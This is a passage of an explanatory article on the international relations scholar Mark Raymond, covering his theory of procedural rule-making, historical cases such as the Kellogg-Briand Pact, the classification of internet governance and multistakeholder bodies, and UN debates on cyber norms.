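# Mark Raymond on how rules are made for the internet, cyberspace and AI

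## Mark Raymond and the theory of rule-making

Mark Raymond is an international relations scholar who studies how governments, companies and other actors make, change and interpret the rules of world politics. He completed a doctorate in political science at the University of Toronto in 2011. From 2012 to 2014 he was a research fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, where he wrote about the internet. He has taught at the University of Oklahoma since 2014 and became founding director of its Cyber Governance and Policy Center in 2017. In 2019 he was a senior advisor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress created to develop a national strategy for cyberspace.

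The University of Oklahoma's *Mark Raymond* page lists him as Wick Cary Associate Professor of International Relations, director of the center, associate director for international security policy at the Oklahoma Aerospace and Defense Innovation Institute, and associate editor of the journal *International Theory*. The center seems to be changing its name. The university's *Cyber Governance and Policy Center* page now gives the name as the Center for the Study of Emerging Technologies and lists Raymond as co-director with the historian Hunter Heyck.

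Raymond developed the theory by studying traditional diplomacy, then applied it to cyberspace. Raymond's curriculum vitae at the University of Oklahoma lists a 2007 conference paper, "Secondary Rules in World Politics", and, by 2010, papers on European diplomacy after Napoleon and on the interwar ban on war. The first commentaries on the internet date from 2012.

### Norms, regimes and rules about rules

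Raymond belongs to the constructivist school. Realists, its main rivals, explain what states do by power and the need for security. Constructivists reply that power alone doesn't determine what a government wants or whom it fears. In Alexander Wendt's well-known example, a few North Korean nuclear weapons worry Washington more than hundreds of British ones because of how the governments see each other. In *When “Old” Constructivism Was New*, Finnemore and Wendt look back on the school they helped to found and date its appearance and spread to the 1990s.

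Much constructivist research concerns norms. A norm is a shared expectation about what conduct is appropriate for a given kind of actor, whether or not it is also law. For example, host countries are expected not to arrest foreign diplomats, which is also a legal obligation, and heads of government are expected to congratulate a newly elected counterpart, which is not. In Stephen Krasner's standard definition, a regime consists of the "principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures" in one area of policy, such as trade. A regime complex is a set of regimes and institutions that overlap in one area, with none having authority over the others. The rules that connect the parts of a complex are often informal, which makes them hard for outsiders to see.

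Raymond studies procedural rules, which are rules about how other rules are made, changed, interpreted and applied. They differ from the more familiar rules of conduct, which forbid or require something. The distinction comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who called rules of conduct "primary" and rules about rules "secondary". Miles Evers (2021), in *Review Essay 56* of the H-Diplo/ISSF forum, gives an example of each from international law. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons contains primary rules. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is a set of secondary rules, because it governs how states conclude and alter treaties on any subject.

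Hart doubted that international law had many secondary rules, since it has no legislature and no court that every state must obey. Raymond adopts Hart's distinction between primary and secondary rules but does not share this doubt. In his view, secondary rules need not be legal or even written, and they include diplomatic customs about who speaks for a state or which questions call for a general conference.

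### The argument of the book

Raymond (2019) sets out the full theory in one book, *Social Practices of Rule-Making in World Politics*. It opens with a complaint about his own school, constructivism. Constructivists had described persuasion, socialization, learning, norm cascades, localization, contestation and several other ways in which shared rules come about or change. Nearly every case study had its own mechanism, and nobody had settled whether these were rival explanations, stages of one process, or different names for the same thing.

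Behind this confusion, Raymond finds two questions that the field had not asked. The first is how actors know how to carry out any of these activities in a given setting, and the second is how they know which activity the setting calls for. He points out that an argument that wins in a courtroom may do badly in a romance, and the people involved generally know this before they speak.

The usual explanations of why some proposals succeed don't help much. One is that people accept new ideas that fit the ideas they already have. But this doesn't explain why one proposal beats another that fits equally well, or why an ill-fitting idea occasionally succeeds, and campaigners work hard to make their ideas seem to fit. Another explanation is based on campaigners' tactics. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, for instance, concluded that activists do best with causes they can frame as protecting the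 vulnerable from harm or as securing equality of opportunity. Raymond regards this as a generalization from cases, which may be true of one social setting and not of another.

Raymond argues that both accounts leave out procedure. People who take part in world politics also take part in what he calls a social practice of rule-making, a patterned activity with its own rules, in which they propose, debate and judge changes to rules. These procedural rules, which he calls an "instruction manual", determine who may propose what and in which form, what counts as evidence, and how others may properly object. A diplomat who has absorbed them knows when to bargain, when to cite precedent and when to call for a conference. This knowledge explains the choice among the constructivists' many mechanisms.

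Emanuel Adler and Vincent Pouliot, who brought the term "practice" into the field, use it to mean a meaningful pattern of action that people perform more or less competently by drawing on shared background knowledge. Raymond, whose doctoral committee included Adler, thinks "background knowledge" is too broad to guide research and suggests that scholars look for procedural rules instead. He still sees practice as more than obedience to rules, and compares it to jazz, where a player is free to improvise but will sound like an amateur without a deep knowledge of the form.

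Governments judge a proposal both on its content and on whether the proposer followed the accepted procedure. Other things being equal, a proposal that follows the procedure is more likely to win agreement than one that doesn't. This is true even when governments are insincere, because a cynical government still has to present its demand in a form others will recognize, and a cynical opponent will seize on any lapse. The rules give an advantage to those who use them well, and they also favour some actors over others from the start.

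Raymond says that if his theory is right, the evidence should show participants presenting and evaluating proposals by reference to procedure, criticizing each other's conduct and justifying their own. It should also show that more competent proposals win agreement more often.

The second prediction risks being circular, because Raymond shares Adler and Pouliot's view that competence is something an audience attributes to a performer. If the audience's acceptance were the only sign of a competent proposal, "competent proposals succeed" would be true by definition. Participants argue about procedure while the matter is still open, so a historian can in principle use records of those arguments to assess the procedure before looking at the result. How well this works depends on the documents in each case.

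### The ban on war, 1927 to 1928

The Kellogg-Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty in which most of the world's states renounced war, best shows what is distinctive about the theory.

The idea came from outside government. Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer, and James Shotwell, a historian at Columbia University, campaigned in the United States for a legal ban on war. They differed over details, but according to *The Rise and Fall of Euro-American Inter-State War*, both thought a ban would let countries disarm and settle their quarrels peacefully. The campaigners eventually won over the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand. In June 1927 France formally presented the United States with a draft "Pact of Perpetual Friendship" between the two countries.

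Neither President Coolidge nor Secretary of State Frank Kellogg wanted a treaty in which the United States and France promised never to fight each other. It would have been close to an alliance, because it would have limited what the United States could do in any war between France and another country. But the proposal was popular, and refusing it would have looked bad. Kellogg agreed to talk and then stalled, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact to Outlaw War* recounts. In December 1927 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee told him that it preferred a general treaty to a bilateral one. Kellogg then proposed to France that the two countries invite all others to join them in renouncing war.

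This was a good procedural move because Briand had presented a bilateral political bargain as a matter of high principle. The accepted way to lay down a general principle of international law was a treaty open to all, and Briand could hardly explain why the renunciation of war should bind only two countries. In Raymond's account, both governments used procedural rules tactically throughout the negotiation, each hoping the other would either drop the subject or accept a bad deal, but neither dropped it. According to Evers, secondary rules that required multilateralism turned a two-party pact into a nearly universal one.

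Other governments then had to answer, and Raymond finds that even states in very different positions saw the same political problems in the text, reasoned about them in similar ways and came to similar conclusions. Japan and the Soviet Union, both relative newcomers to this kind of diplomacy, replied as competently as anyone. The treaty's brief text lists no exceptions, but governments made clear in the notes they exchanged before signing that they kept the right of self-defence. As Raymond states it, the resulting rule was a ban on force except in self-defence and collective security.

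More than a dozen countries signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris on August 27, 1928. By 1934, 63 had ratified it, making it the most widely ratified treaty in history at the time, according to Waging Nonviolence (2018).

The case is useful to Raymond because neither Briand nor Kellogg had set out to produce this treaty. A treaty that neither sponsor had wanted is less surprising if procedural rules help steer negotiations than if power and interests alone determine what states get.

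A sceptic could reasonably reply that everyone signed the pact because signing required nothing of them. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that universal membership made the pact largely ineffective, to Kellogg's benefit. Later events seem to support the sceptic. The Carnegie Council's *Was the 1928 Paris Peace Pact really a failure?* (2018) quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro on Japan's invasion of China in 1931, Italy's of Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's of Poland in 1939. War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law* sums up the realist view that the pact's drafters had misunderstood the nature of power.

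Raymond answers that the rule survived the war. The United Nations Charter kept it in recognizable form, and the rule took away a right that sovereign states had previously held. This is a fair answer to the charge that the pact left nothing behind, but it doesn't address the objection that signing demanded little of governments. That probably does explain why so many were willing to sign something. It doesn't explain why they signed a universal treaty or wrote their replies so carefully, and Raymond's explanation of those choices looks better than the alternative.

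### The other cases, and the question of power

The book's earliest case covers 1815 to 1822, when the victors over Napoleon began to manage European crises jointly through meetings called the Concert of Europe. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, wanted the leaders to meet regularly to prevent wars. Defence in Depth's *The Concert of Europe* (2014) describes how the formal congresses broke down in 1822 but the powers went on meeting whenever a crisis arose.

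Raymond addresses power most directly in his discussion of the Congress of Vienna. Prince Talleyrand represented France, which had just lost the war, and won it a place among the great powers by insisting on the procedural commitment to a congress of all the parties to the conflict. Raymond also compares two proposals for keeping the peace. The Russian tsar's Holy Alliance failed and the Quadruple Alliance of Russia, Austria, Prussia and Britain succeeded, although he considers them similar in substance. He attributes the different outcomes partly to procedure.

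The comparison is the closest the book comes to a controlled experiment, but it holds only if the two proposals were alike, which is open to doubt. The tsar's text was a pledge of Christian brotherhood among monarchs, while the Quadruple Alliance committed four powers to act together against a renewed French threat. A government could prefer the alliance for its content, regardless of procedure.

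Talleyrand's success also has a rival explanation. Austria and Britain had their own reasons to want France back as a counterweight to Russia and Prussia, and a clever procedural argument may have been the excuse they needed. Historians and political scientists have never agreed on what held the Concert together. The American research organization RAND sorts them into three camps, one of which is the realists, who emphasize the distribution of power. Raymond doesn't refute that camp, but he can show that states had to use procedure to advance their interests, and that Talleyrand, Castlereagh and the Austrian minister Metternich gained more from it than less skilful colleagues.

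The remaining two cases differ in how far the parties shared procedures for making rules. Between 1996 and 2003, al-Qaeda and the US government each spoke at length about how the world's rules ought to be made, but each relied on its own culture's procedures. Raymond likens the result to the Tower of Babel. A United Nations group of government experts on the conduct of states in cyberspace shared enough procedure to agree in 2013 that existing international law applied there, even as relations between Russia and the West were deteriorating.

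The al-Qaeda chapter is interesting because it differs from the others. Both sides knew that conflict was coming whatever they said, so Raymond asks why they made procedural arguments at all, when such arguments rarely rouse the public. He answers that they believed the arguments, and had tied their ideas of legitimate rule-making to their ideas of what a political community is for. This is harder to establish than anything in the Kellogg-Briand chapter, since it concerns what people privately believed. The case also shows a limit of the theory. A proposal needs shared procedure to succeed, and where the parties share none, skill in one's own procedure doesn't help persuade the other side.

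All four cases come from international security, and Raymond chose them partly because they are difficult for his theory. Most theorists expect power and material interest to override everything else when security is at stake. If procedure shapes outcomes even there, it should do so in calmer fields. This reasoning is sound, but three of the four cases are also formal negotiations among professional diplomats, where one would expect procedure to matter most. Raymond more or less grants this when he calls for research on less formal settings to see whether formality changes the results.

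In these four cases, procedure explains well the form a rule takes and how it comes about, and sometimes a result that nobody intended. The evidence doesn't establish that procedure explains outcomes better than power or interest. Raymond's prediction holds "all things equal", and things were seldom equal in these cases. They also can't settle whether procedure would have outweighed the opposition of a determined great power with a strong interest at stake.

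### What reviewers made of it

Evers, who works on US diplomatic history and security at the University of Connecticut, called the book "a fantastic achievement". He had once asked a colleague how rules, norms, practices and habits relate to one another, and the colleague said that nobody knew. He thought Raymond had supplied an answer: norms and practices are complementary, and secondary rules are the knowledge that makes a practice possible. Evers also valued the book for what it adds to the study of power. Scholars of power inside institutions tend to ask who holds the top positions and who sets the agenda. Raymond shows that skill with procedure helps decide who gets into those positions, which on this reading makes command of procedure a form of power.

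The reviewer for *Perspectives on Politics*, quoted in the publisher's description of Raymond's book, said that Raymond extended earlier work on practices from particular activities, such as diplomacy, to argument in general. According to the reviewer, this let him explain how rules change as well as what they consist of.

Evers had three complaints. Raymond explains how secondary rules shape disputes over primary rules, but he has no theory of how secondary rules change, even though states also dispute secondary rules such as sovereignty and multilateralism. His cases are all modern, so they don't show how rules were made under different procedures, such as those of the premodern city-states he mentions in passing. He also doesn't show which procedural rules go with which of the constructivists' mechanisms.

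The last complaint is the most serious, because it concerns the gap Raymond set out to fill. He promised to tell readers when actors will persuade and when they will contest or localize. He gives them a reason to think that the answer lies in procedural rules, and advises them to classify the mechanisms by the rules that structure them. This may well be a good research programme, but someone still has to carry it out. The complaint about change matters more in practice, since governments that dislike the existing procedures have good reason to attack them. In the book's first chapter, Raymond does grant in general terms that procedural rules have changed over time and that, like all rules, they survive only as long as people keep acting on them.

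Raymond defines practices by their rules. In *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (2025), Bernstein, Glas and Laurence observe that scholars of norms tend to treat practices as part of norms, while scholars of practices do the reverse. (Steven Bernstein, like Adler, was on Raymond's doctoral committee.) They would keep the two separate because each can change without the other. For example, officials may gradually adopt new habits without anyone amending a rule, and a researcher who treats the habit as a rule will miss the change. This warning applies to Raymond to some extent, though he anticipates part of it. He accepts that what people do can diverge from the rules they profess, and that an apparent breach may be obedience to another, unwritten rule. He says that telling these cases apart is an empirical question, and often a difficult one for the participants as well.

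## Who governs the internet, and what kind of good it is

### Commons or club

In *Puncturing the Myth of the Internet as a Commons* (2013), Raymond argues that the internet is not a commons and that calling it one directs policy at a problem that hardly exists. Many people were using the label by the early 2010s. A 2011 NATO report grouped cyberspace with the high seas, international airspace and outer space in a "global commons", and newspaper columnists warned of a tragedy of the commons online.

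Economists sort goods into four kinds, based on whether they are rivalrous and whether they are excludable. A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less of it, or a worse version, for everyone else. It is excludable if somebody can keep people from using it, for instance by charging for it.

| | Easy to exclude people | Hard to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous** | Private good, such as a loaf of bread | Commons, such as an ocean fishery |
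| **Not rivalrous** | Club good, such as satellite television | Public good, such as national defence |

A commons is fragile because each user keeps the whole benefit of taking more, while all users share the resulting loss. Garrett Hardin concluded in 1968 that users tend to destroy a commons by overusing it. Elinor Ostrom later showed that many communities avoid this by making their own rules.

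Raymond argues that the internet as a whole is the opposite of rivalrous, because it becomes more useful to each member as others join. It gets congested only in places and at busy times, and operators already manage this by building more capacity, routing traffic more efficiently and charging heavy users more. Even the NATO report conceded that people can't use cyberspace up.

The evidence on exclusion is stronger. Governments order providers to block websites, and Egypt and Myanmar have temporarily shut off service altogether. Newspapers have paywalls. Free wi-fi usually comes from a business that pays for the connection and can cut off anyone who breaks its terms. Raymond admits that some exclusion is also possible at sea and in the air, so the difference is one of degree. But shutting people out is far easier online, and cyberspace depends entirely on manufactured equipment, most of it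 privately owned.

Some of his examples work less well. He counts denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a website with requests until it stops responding, as a cheap form of exclusion. But these attacks work by using up a server's limited capacity, which is rivalry, and he cites one as a case of congestion in a footnote to the same article. His classification also suits the network as a whole better than some of its parts, such as domain names, which are private goods because only one party can hold a name like cnn.com at a time.

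If the internet is excludable and mostly non-rivalrous, it is a club good, and Raymond describes it as a set of nested clubs. Every user belongs to at least three. The largest is the club of everyone with a connection, and its rules are mainly the technical standards that let machines locate one another and exchange data. People who go online from the same country form another club, governed by that country's laws on matters such as copyright and forbidden content. The third is the customers of a single internet provider, whose contract sets the price and terms of use. Most people also join many smaller clubs, such as a newspaper's subscribers or the staff on a company network. Raymond thinks people mistake the internet for a commons because the largest club has been so easy to join and membership has required so little.

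On this view, overuse matters less than who makes each club's rules and which outsiders those rules affect. In 2008, for example, Pakistan tried to block YouTube at home and accidentally interrupted access around the world. Raymond therefore wants every club to accept a duty to do no harm to other people's use of the network and to repair damage quickly, which is the basis of his "responsibility to troubleshoot". He would leave decisions to the most local level that can handle them effectively. He also wants the three basic clubs to stay open to all and to restrict their members no more than public safety requires. That last recommendation is a political preference that doesn't follow from the economics, since a government could accept Raymond's classification and still build a closed national network.

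Defenders of the commons usually use the word to mean a way of running a resource. An owner who could exclude people may still let everyone in, so proof that exclusion is possible doesn't answer their argument. Lessig (2001), for example, credited the internet's early success to its core resources lying in a commons, outside the control of private owners. Frischmann (2006), likewise treating a commons as a way of running a resource, argued in *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management* that keeping internet infrastructure open to all brings much larger benefits than the debate had recognized. A middle position treats the computers and cables as private property and the communications passing through them as a commons.

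Raymond anticipates some of this by separating the claim that the internet is a commons from the claim that knowledge ought to be free. He cites Lessig's later work to show that openness depends on rules people make, including those written into software. He is right about the economics, but he doesn't refute the case for open access, and he seems content with that.

### What counts as multistakeholder governance

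Internet governance is commonly described as "multistakeholder", meaning that governments, companies and civil society make the rules together. *Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) examines whether the word describes anything definite. Laura DeNardis, then at American University, studies the politics of internet architecture.

Raymond and DeNardis took their model from John Ruggie's 1992 study of multilateralism. An earlier definition had covered any coordination of policy among three or more states. Ruggie objected that the number of states matters less than the relations among them. In multilateral governance proper, general principles apply to every state alike, whatever any one of them wants on a given occasion. Raymond and DeNardis wanted to know whether multistakeholder governance has a core of this kind, so they started from a thin definition that didn't assume one.

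By that definition, two or more classes of actor take part in a common governance enterprise, on issues they regard as public, under "polyarchic authority relations constituted by procedural rules". The classes are states, intergovernmental organizations such as the World Bank, firms, and civil society, which includes campaign groups, social movements and private individuals. A treaty among states doesn't qualify, and neither does an industry association, because each involves only one class. Governance here means coordinated management by several centres of decision, directed at particular outcomes. Whether an issue is public depends on what the participants think, because the boundary between public and private shifts and is disputed. Procedural rules are central to Raymond's general theory, and here they mainly determine who may join and who may vote.

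"Polyarchic" needs more explanation. Raymond and DeNardis distinguish four kinds of authority relation:

- In a **hierarchy**, one actor may command and the others must obey.
- In a **heterogeneous polyarchy**, several actors hold authority but have different formal powers, like the branches of a government.
- In a **homogeneous polyarchy**, they have similar formal powers, like citizens with one vote each.
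- In an **anarchy**, there are no authority relations at all.

Only the two polyarchies count as multistakeholder governance. A strict hierarchy doesn't qualify because the subordinates take no part in governing. Anarchy is also excluded, since people who govern something jointly must at least accept the authority of the rules that set up the arrangement. Raymond and DeNardis tentatively suggest that their colleagues may have been wrong to call the international system an anarchy. States make international law under rules that give them formally equal powers, which looks more like a homogeneous polyarchy.

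Four classes of actor can combine in eleven ways: six pairs, four groups of three, and one group of all four. Each combination can have either of two kinds of polyarchy, which gives 22 possible forms. The article examines five bodies in detail.

| Body | Task | Classes of actor | Authority relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) | Coordinates domain names and internet addresses | All four | Heterogeneous polyarchy |
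| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Writes core technical standards | States, firms, civil society | Homogeneous polyarchy |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | UN agency for telecommunications | All four | Hierarchy, so not multistakeholder |
| International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) | Sets standards for securities markets | States, intergovernmental organizations, firms | Mainly heterogeneous polyarchy |
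| UN Global Compact | Promotes responsible business conduct | All four | Heterogeneous polyarchy |

ICANN is a Californian non-profit company, founded in 1998. Governments sit on an advisory committee, and the board must either follow the committee's formal advice or explain in writing why it won't. The IETF has no members and no formal votes. Anyone may join its mailing lists, and it adopts standards by "rough consensus and running code". At the ITU, companies can pay to join and take part in study groups, but only the 193 member states can change its treaties. (The article contradicts itself on whether campaign groups may join too. The classification doesn't depend on it.)

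The two cases from outside the internet show that the form is more widespread than its admirers in the technical community tend to think. IOSCO is the odder of the two because a private self-regulating body can become a full voting member if it is the main securities regulator in its territory, which ranks it above some government agencies. The Global Compact asks companies to adopt principles on human rights, labour and the environment but cannot enforce them. Raymond and DeNardis also provisionally classify several other bodies. The Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, resembles ICANN in form, while the Roundtable on Sustainable Biomaterials is a homogeneous polyarchy with all four classes of actor.

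Raymond and DeNardis break internet governance into 43 tasks and list who mainly performs each. Private operators connect their networks by contract, social media companies write their own privacy policies, and governments conclude treaties on intellectual property, all without a formal role for the other classes of actor. Raymond and DeNardis conclude that many important tasks are in reality closer to industry self-regulation. They also reject the idea of a single system that somebody could control, and prefer Nye's (2014) description of a cyber regime complex of public and private institutions.

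### An inchoate institution

Raymond and DeNardis call multistakeholder governance "inchoate" because its rules and practices are still in flux. Every multilateral arrangement admits only states and treats them as formally equal, but multistakeholder bodies differ in who can belong and what powers members have. Raymond and DeNardis think it would be premature to dismiss the term as a buzzword, since people evidently find the idea useful and it is worth learning why.

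Their definition contributes to the variety they found. It is broad enough that they suggest treating parts of the European Union's work as a case, because some intergovernmental organizations act independently of the states that created them. A category that includes both the European Union and an engineers' mailing list is unlikely to have a clear set of shared features. They acknowledge that they chose a broad definition and may have to narrow it.

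A better reason for the lack of a settled form is that the participants disagree about procedure. Raymond and DeNardis identify five partly overlapping views:

- Rich democracies accept treaties among states, along with regular consultation of companies and others.
- Russia and China favour strong sovereignty and privileges for great powers.
- Many postcolonial states want sovereign equality and trust established UN bodies.
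- Engineers expect open argument and rough consensus.
- Companies are used to boards, shareholders and private contracts.

These groups can't easily settle a dispute over substance when they don't agree on what would count as settling it. Raymond and DeNardis therefore advise them to find a workable compromise on procedure first. This is Raymond's general theory applied to the internet, and it explains rather well why these quarrels persist. It is less helpful on how to reach that compromise, since negotiators would need an agreed procedure for that too.

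The two also regard multistakeholder governance as one possible means to ends such as human rights or a secure network, not as good in itself, and they think some tasks may be better left to companies or governments. Support for it can hide other motives. A government may call for formal multistakeholder arrangements to gain power over matters it never controlled, and an established company may praise the existing ones to keep newcomers out.

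### The critics

The lawyer Jeremy Malcolm, then at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the label was used too broadly. While Raymond and DeNardis classify governance processes, Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, proposes four criteria for evaluating them. He argues that a process should include the views of everyone with a significant interest in the problem. It should also balance participants' power, so that Facebook's views on privacy count without overriding those of governments and the public. The body and its participants should be accountable to each other, and participation should be connected to a forum where decisions are made.

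Judging whether a body is fair requires Malcolm's criteria as well as the taxonomy, because the taxonomy records only formal powers. Participants with equal formal powers can have very unequal influence. The IETF, for example, is classed as a homogeneous polyarchy, although taking a real part in it requires technical skill, fluent English and often money for travel. Raymond and DeNardis mention these barriers but don't use them in the classification.

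Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, would drop the word altogether. In a keynote that the Internet Governance Project (2024) published, Mueller says that the founders of ICANN and similar bodies never used it and spoke instead of privatization. The term came from UN conferences and caught on among internet people between 2002 and 2005, during the World Summit on the Information Society, where governments challenged ICANN's right to make policy. It softened the awkward message that the new institutions took power away from states. Mueller calls it "a longer, uglier word for pluralism" and says that it hides the real question of who decides.

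Raymond and DeNardis do ask who decides, and they try to answer with their categories of authority relations. But Mueller's objection still identifies a weakness in the taxonomy. Heterogeneous polyarchy covers both ICANN, where governments advise a private board, and IOSCO, where government regulators generally have the upper hand. For Mueller, this difference matters most. Mueller also doubts that anyone can easily repeat ICANN's success. ICANN had leverage because everyone online needs a single consistent set of names, and Mueller sees nothing comparable that would bring the parties together over artificial intelligence.

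Taggart and Abraham (2023), in *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, object to treating multistakeholder governance as an institution. They define it as a norm, the expectation that everyone who affects a global problem or suffers from it should help to address it. Using this definition, they find hardly any multistakeholder governance in finance and name IOSCO among the exclusive, opaque bodies that run the sector. Raymond and DeNardis count IOSCO as an example of multistakeholder governance, which is a less natural reading, since few people would expect a body of regulators and stock exchanges to qualify.

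Taggart and Abraham also show how unevenly the practice has spread. In the dataset they use, the United States takes part in 248 multistakeholder initiatives, Britain in 177, China in 64 and South Africa in 57. They argue that the norm is unlikely to replace diplomacy among states as the usual way of governing, and that Western governments and companies use it to absorb opposition. Their internet example is Brazil, whose president denounced the United States after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, but then hosted a large multistakeholder conference, NETmundial, instead of pressing for ITU control.

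The counts support the claim about spread but are much weaker evidence about motive, and the Brazilian case can be read another way. The United States announced in 2014 that it would give up its oversight of ICANN, and did so in 2016. Taggart and Abraham call the announcement a moderate concession, while Mueller regards the outcome as a watershed. If Brazil was co-opted, it at least got something in return that many governments had wanted for a decade.

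Flonk, Jachtenfuchs and Obendiek, in *Authority conflicts in internet governance*, traced four major disputes and found the existing order still in place despite aggressive attempts to build rivals to it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the World Summit and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The forum grew out of the summit and brings governments, companies and civil society together to talk. Raymond and DeNardis had judged its influence on policy to be limited, and Malcolm had found it poorly connected to any body with the power to act; making it permanent changes neither. Mueller sees pressure on ICANN coming from American and European regulators as well as from authoritarian governments, which generally prefer forums where only states decide.

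### Why the internet became contentious

Raymond's work at CIGI offers an explanation of how internet governance turned from a technical matter into a diplomatic one. In *Reimagining the Internet* (2013), Raymond and Gordon Smith, a former Canadian deputy foreign minister, say that the early engineers built their own values into the network, including openness, anonymity and indifference to borders. These values clashed with ordinary ideas of sovereignty, but that mattered little until banks, power grids and billions of dollars in trade came to depend on the internet. Crime and espionage followed, and states then wanted a say in how it was run. At a conference in Dubai in December 2012, talks on a new telecommunications treaty broke down after an informal poll turned into an official vote, against the ITU's custom of deciding by consensus. Eighty-nine states signed the treaty and 55 said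 publicly that they wouldn't. As a result, a state bound only by the old treaty would have no treaty in force with a state bound only by the new one. The paper became the opening chapter of *Organized Chaos* (2014), a collection edited by Raymond and Smith, and Raymond returned to the subject with four co-authors in *The Emergence of Contention in Global Internet Governance* (2015).

Raymond and DeNardis worked together again on *The Internet of Things as a Global Policy Frontier* (2017), which treats connected devices as a subject for international policy. These are everyday objects, such as cars and household appliances, that contain networked computers. DeNardis returned to the subject in a later book, *The Internet in Everything*. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2020), talk of a borderless internet makes people forget that the physical infrastructure lies within and across national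 borders. The review adds that insecure devices need a multilateral approach because no state or its companies control all of that infrastructure. The 2015 list of tasks suggests why the problem is hard, since it leaves installing security updates mainly to private end users. That arrangement is already weak for laptops, and it is worse for cars.

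## Norms for conduct in cyberspace and the responsibility to troubleshoot

### Old law in a new domain

Governments have discussed the security implications of information technology at the United Nations since 1998. From 2004 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) did much of the work. It was a series of small panels of national officials that could issue a report only if every member agreed. The 2015 group reaffirmed the 2013 agreement on existing international law and added 11 voluntary norms. One is that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. According to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, these norms became the core of the UN's framework for responsible state behaviour.

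Raymond examined these talks as a case in the 2019 book and again in a 2021 article, "Social Practices of Rule-Making for International Law in the Cyber Domain". The agreements caused less controversy than disputes over internet governance that mattered less to the governments involved. According to Raymond, officials knew they were interpreting existing rules and accepted the secondary rules for doing so, which let them agree on an interpretation even though they still wanted different arrangements for governing cyberspace.

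Lawyers apply old law to a new domain largely by analogy. For instance, the laws of war require armies to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, so a lawyer has to ask whether a power station's control software is military or civilian. The 2015 report mentioned this principle of distinction, along with humanity, necessity and proportionality, but gave little guidance on applying them.

Some lawyers would say that the experts only confirmed that international law already applied to cyberspace. According to *Drawing the cyber baseline*, general rules of international law cover every kind of state activity, so nobody has to prove separately that they extend to cyberspace. The agreement still mattered politically, because a government that had endorsed it could no longer deny with much credibility that the law applied.

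Governments can agree that a rule applies and still disagree about what it requires. Schmitt (2020), in *Taming the Lawless Void*, observes that states favour readings that deter their adversaries while preserving their own freedom to respond. One example is sovereignty, which Emily Goldman, a strategist at US Cyber Command, discusses in *Cyberspace and Instability*, edited by Chesney, Shires and Smeets (2023). Britain holds that a state may conduct a remote cyber operation on another's territory without consent if it stays below the threshold of unlawful intervention, while the Netherlands holds that such an operation violates sovereignty.

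A sceptic could say that the 2013 and 2015 groups succeeded because they settled so little, and the 2016–2017 group's failure to produce a report supports this. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* attributes that failure to disagreement over whether the text should name self-defence and international humanitarian law, and over the right to take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may use in response to a wrong against it. The procedure had hardly changed since 2015, so it can't explain why one group succeeded and the next failed.

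What happened next fits Raymond's theory better. The United States obtained a new GGE for 2019–2021, and Russia obtained a rival working group open to every UN member. Raymond (2020), in *Confronting the Ubiquity of Norms in Cyberspace and Cyber Governance*, takes the two parallel groups as a sign that governments understand how membership, voting rules and terms of reference can serve their interests. He expects Russia and China to get better at using such rules as they master procedures that Western democracies have dominated since 1945.

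### Why Raymond denies that cyberspace lacks norms

In February 2020 Admiral Mike Gilday, the chief of US naval operations, said of the daily conflict in cyberspace that "we're not fighting a war where international norms exist". Just Security's *Norm-Skepticism in Cyberspace* called this view wrong and counterproductive. Raymond published his essay on norms a few weeks later, as part of a series on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. The commission had divided its work among task forces on deterrence, persistent engagement (continuous operations to disrupt adversaries) and norms. Raymond objected that this made norms look optional, even though the other two strategies also depend on them.

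Raymond points out that a norm needn't be liberal or peaceful. Article 51 of the UN Charter, for example, is a norm that authorizes violence in self-defence. If the major powers all came to regard regular, damaging cyberattacks as proper conduct, that would also be a norm, though a bad one for the United States. Norms also needn't be complete, universally accepted or always obeyed. Engineers around the world voluntarily follow the internet's technical standards. Even where compliance is poor, a norm gives governments grounds to criticize violations and respond with indictments or sanctions.

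Raymond is plainly right on this definition, but his conclusion depends heavily on it. Gilday may have meant only that no norm was restraining the people attacking American networks, and Raymond doesn't show that one was. His argument is more relevant to what governments do next, because if norms are unavoidable, a government can only choose which ones to promote and how. Raymond wants the State Department to lead this work and to put fair, lasting procedures ahead of quick wins on particular rules. He expects the problems of rule-making to grow as connected devices and artificial intelligence spread, but says nothing else about AI in the essay.

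In his 2023 chapter in Chesney and colleagues, Raymond discusses attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid that Russia is believed to have carried out, though it denies responsibility. The US position was that the attacks didn't breach the GGE's norm on critical infrastructure, because the norm covers only peacetime and the two countries were in conflict. Raymond concludes that a norm of this kind is of limited use if states are willing to break it or can avoid credible blame.

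### Why a ban would not be enough

Raymond (2016), in *Managing Decentralized Cyber Governance*, starts from a problem the GGE hardly touched. Decisions about the internet are made by thousands of governments, courts, companies and technical bodies, who all share the same cables, addresses and protocols. A decision that makes sense in one place can therefore disrupt service for people who had no say in it. His examples include the YouTube outage that Pakistan caused, American seizures of domain names to enforce copyright, and European attempts to apply a "right to be forgotten" to search engines.

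Deliberate attacks also cause side effects. Raymond expects many new and inexperienced groups to acquire cyber capabilities and make mistakes with them. Other harm will be indirect, such as when retaliation between two states interrupts service for third parties, or when operators close off their networks for safety and make the internet less open.

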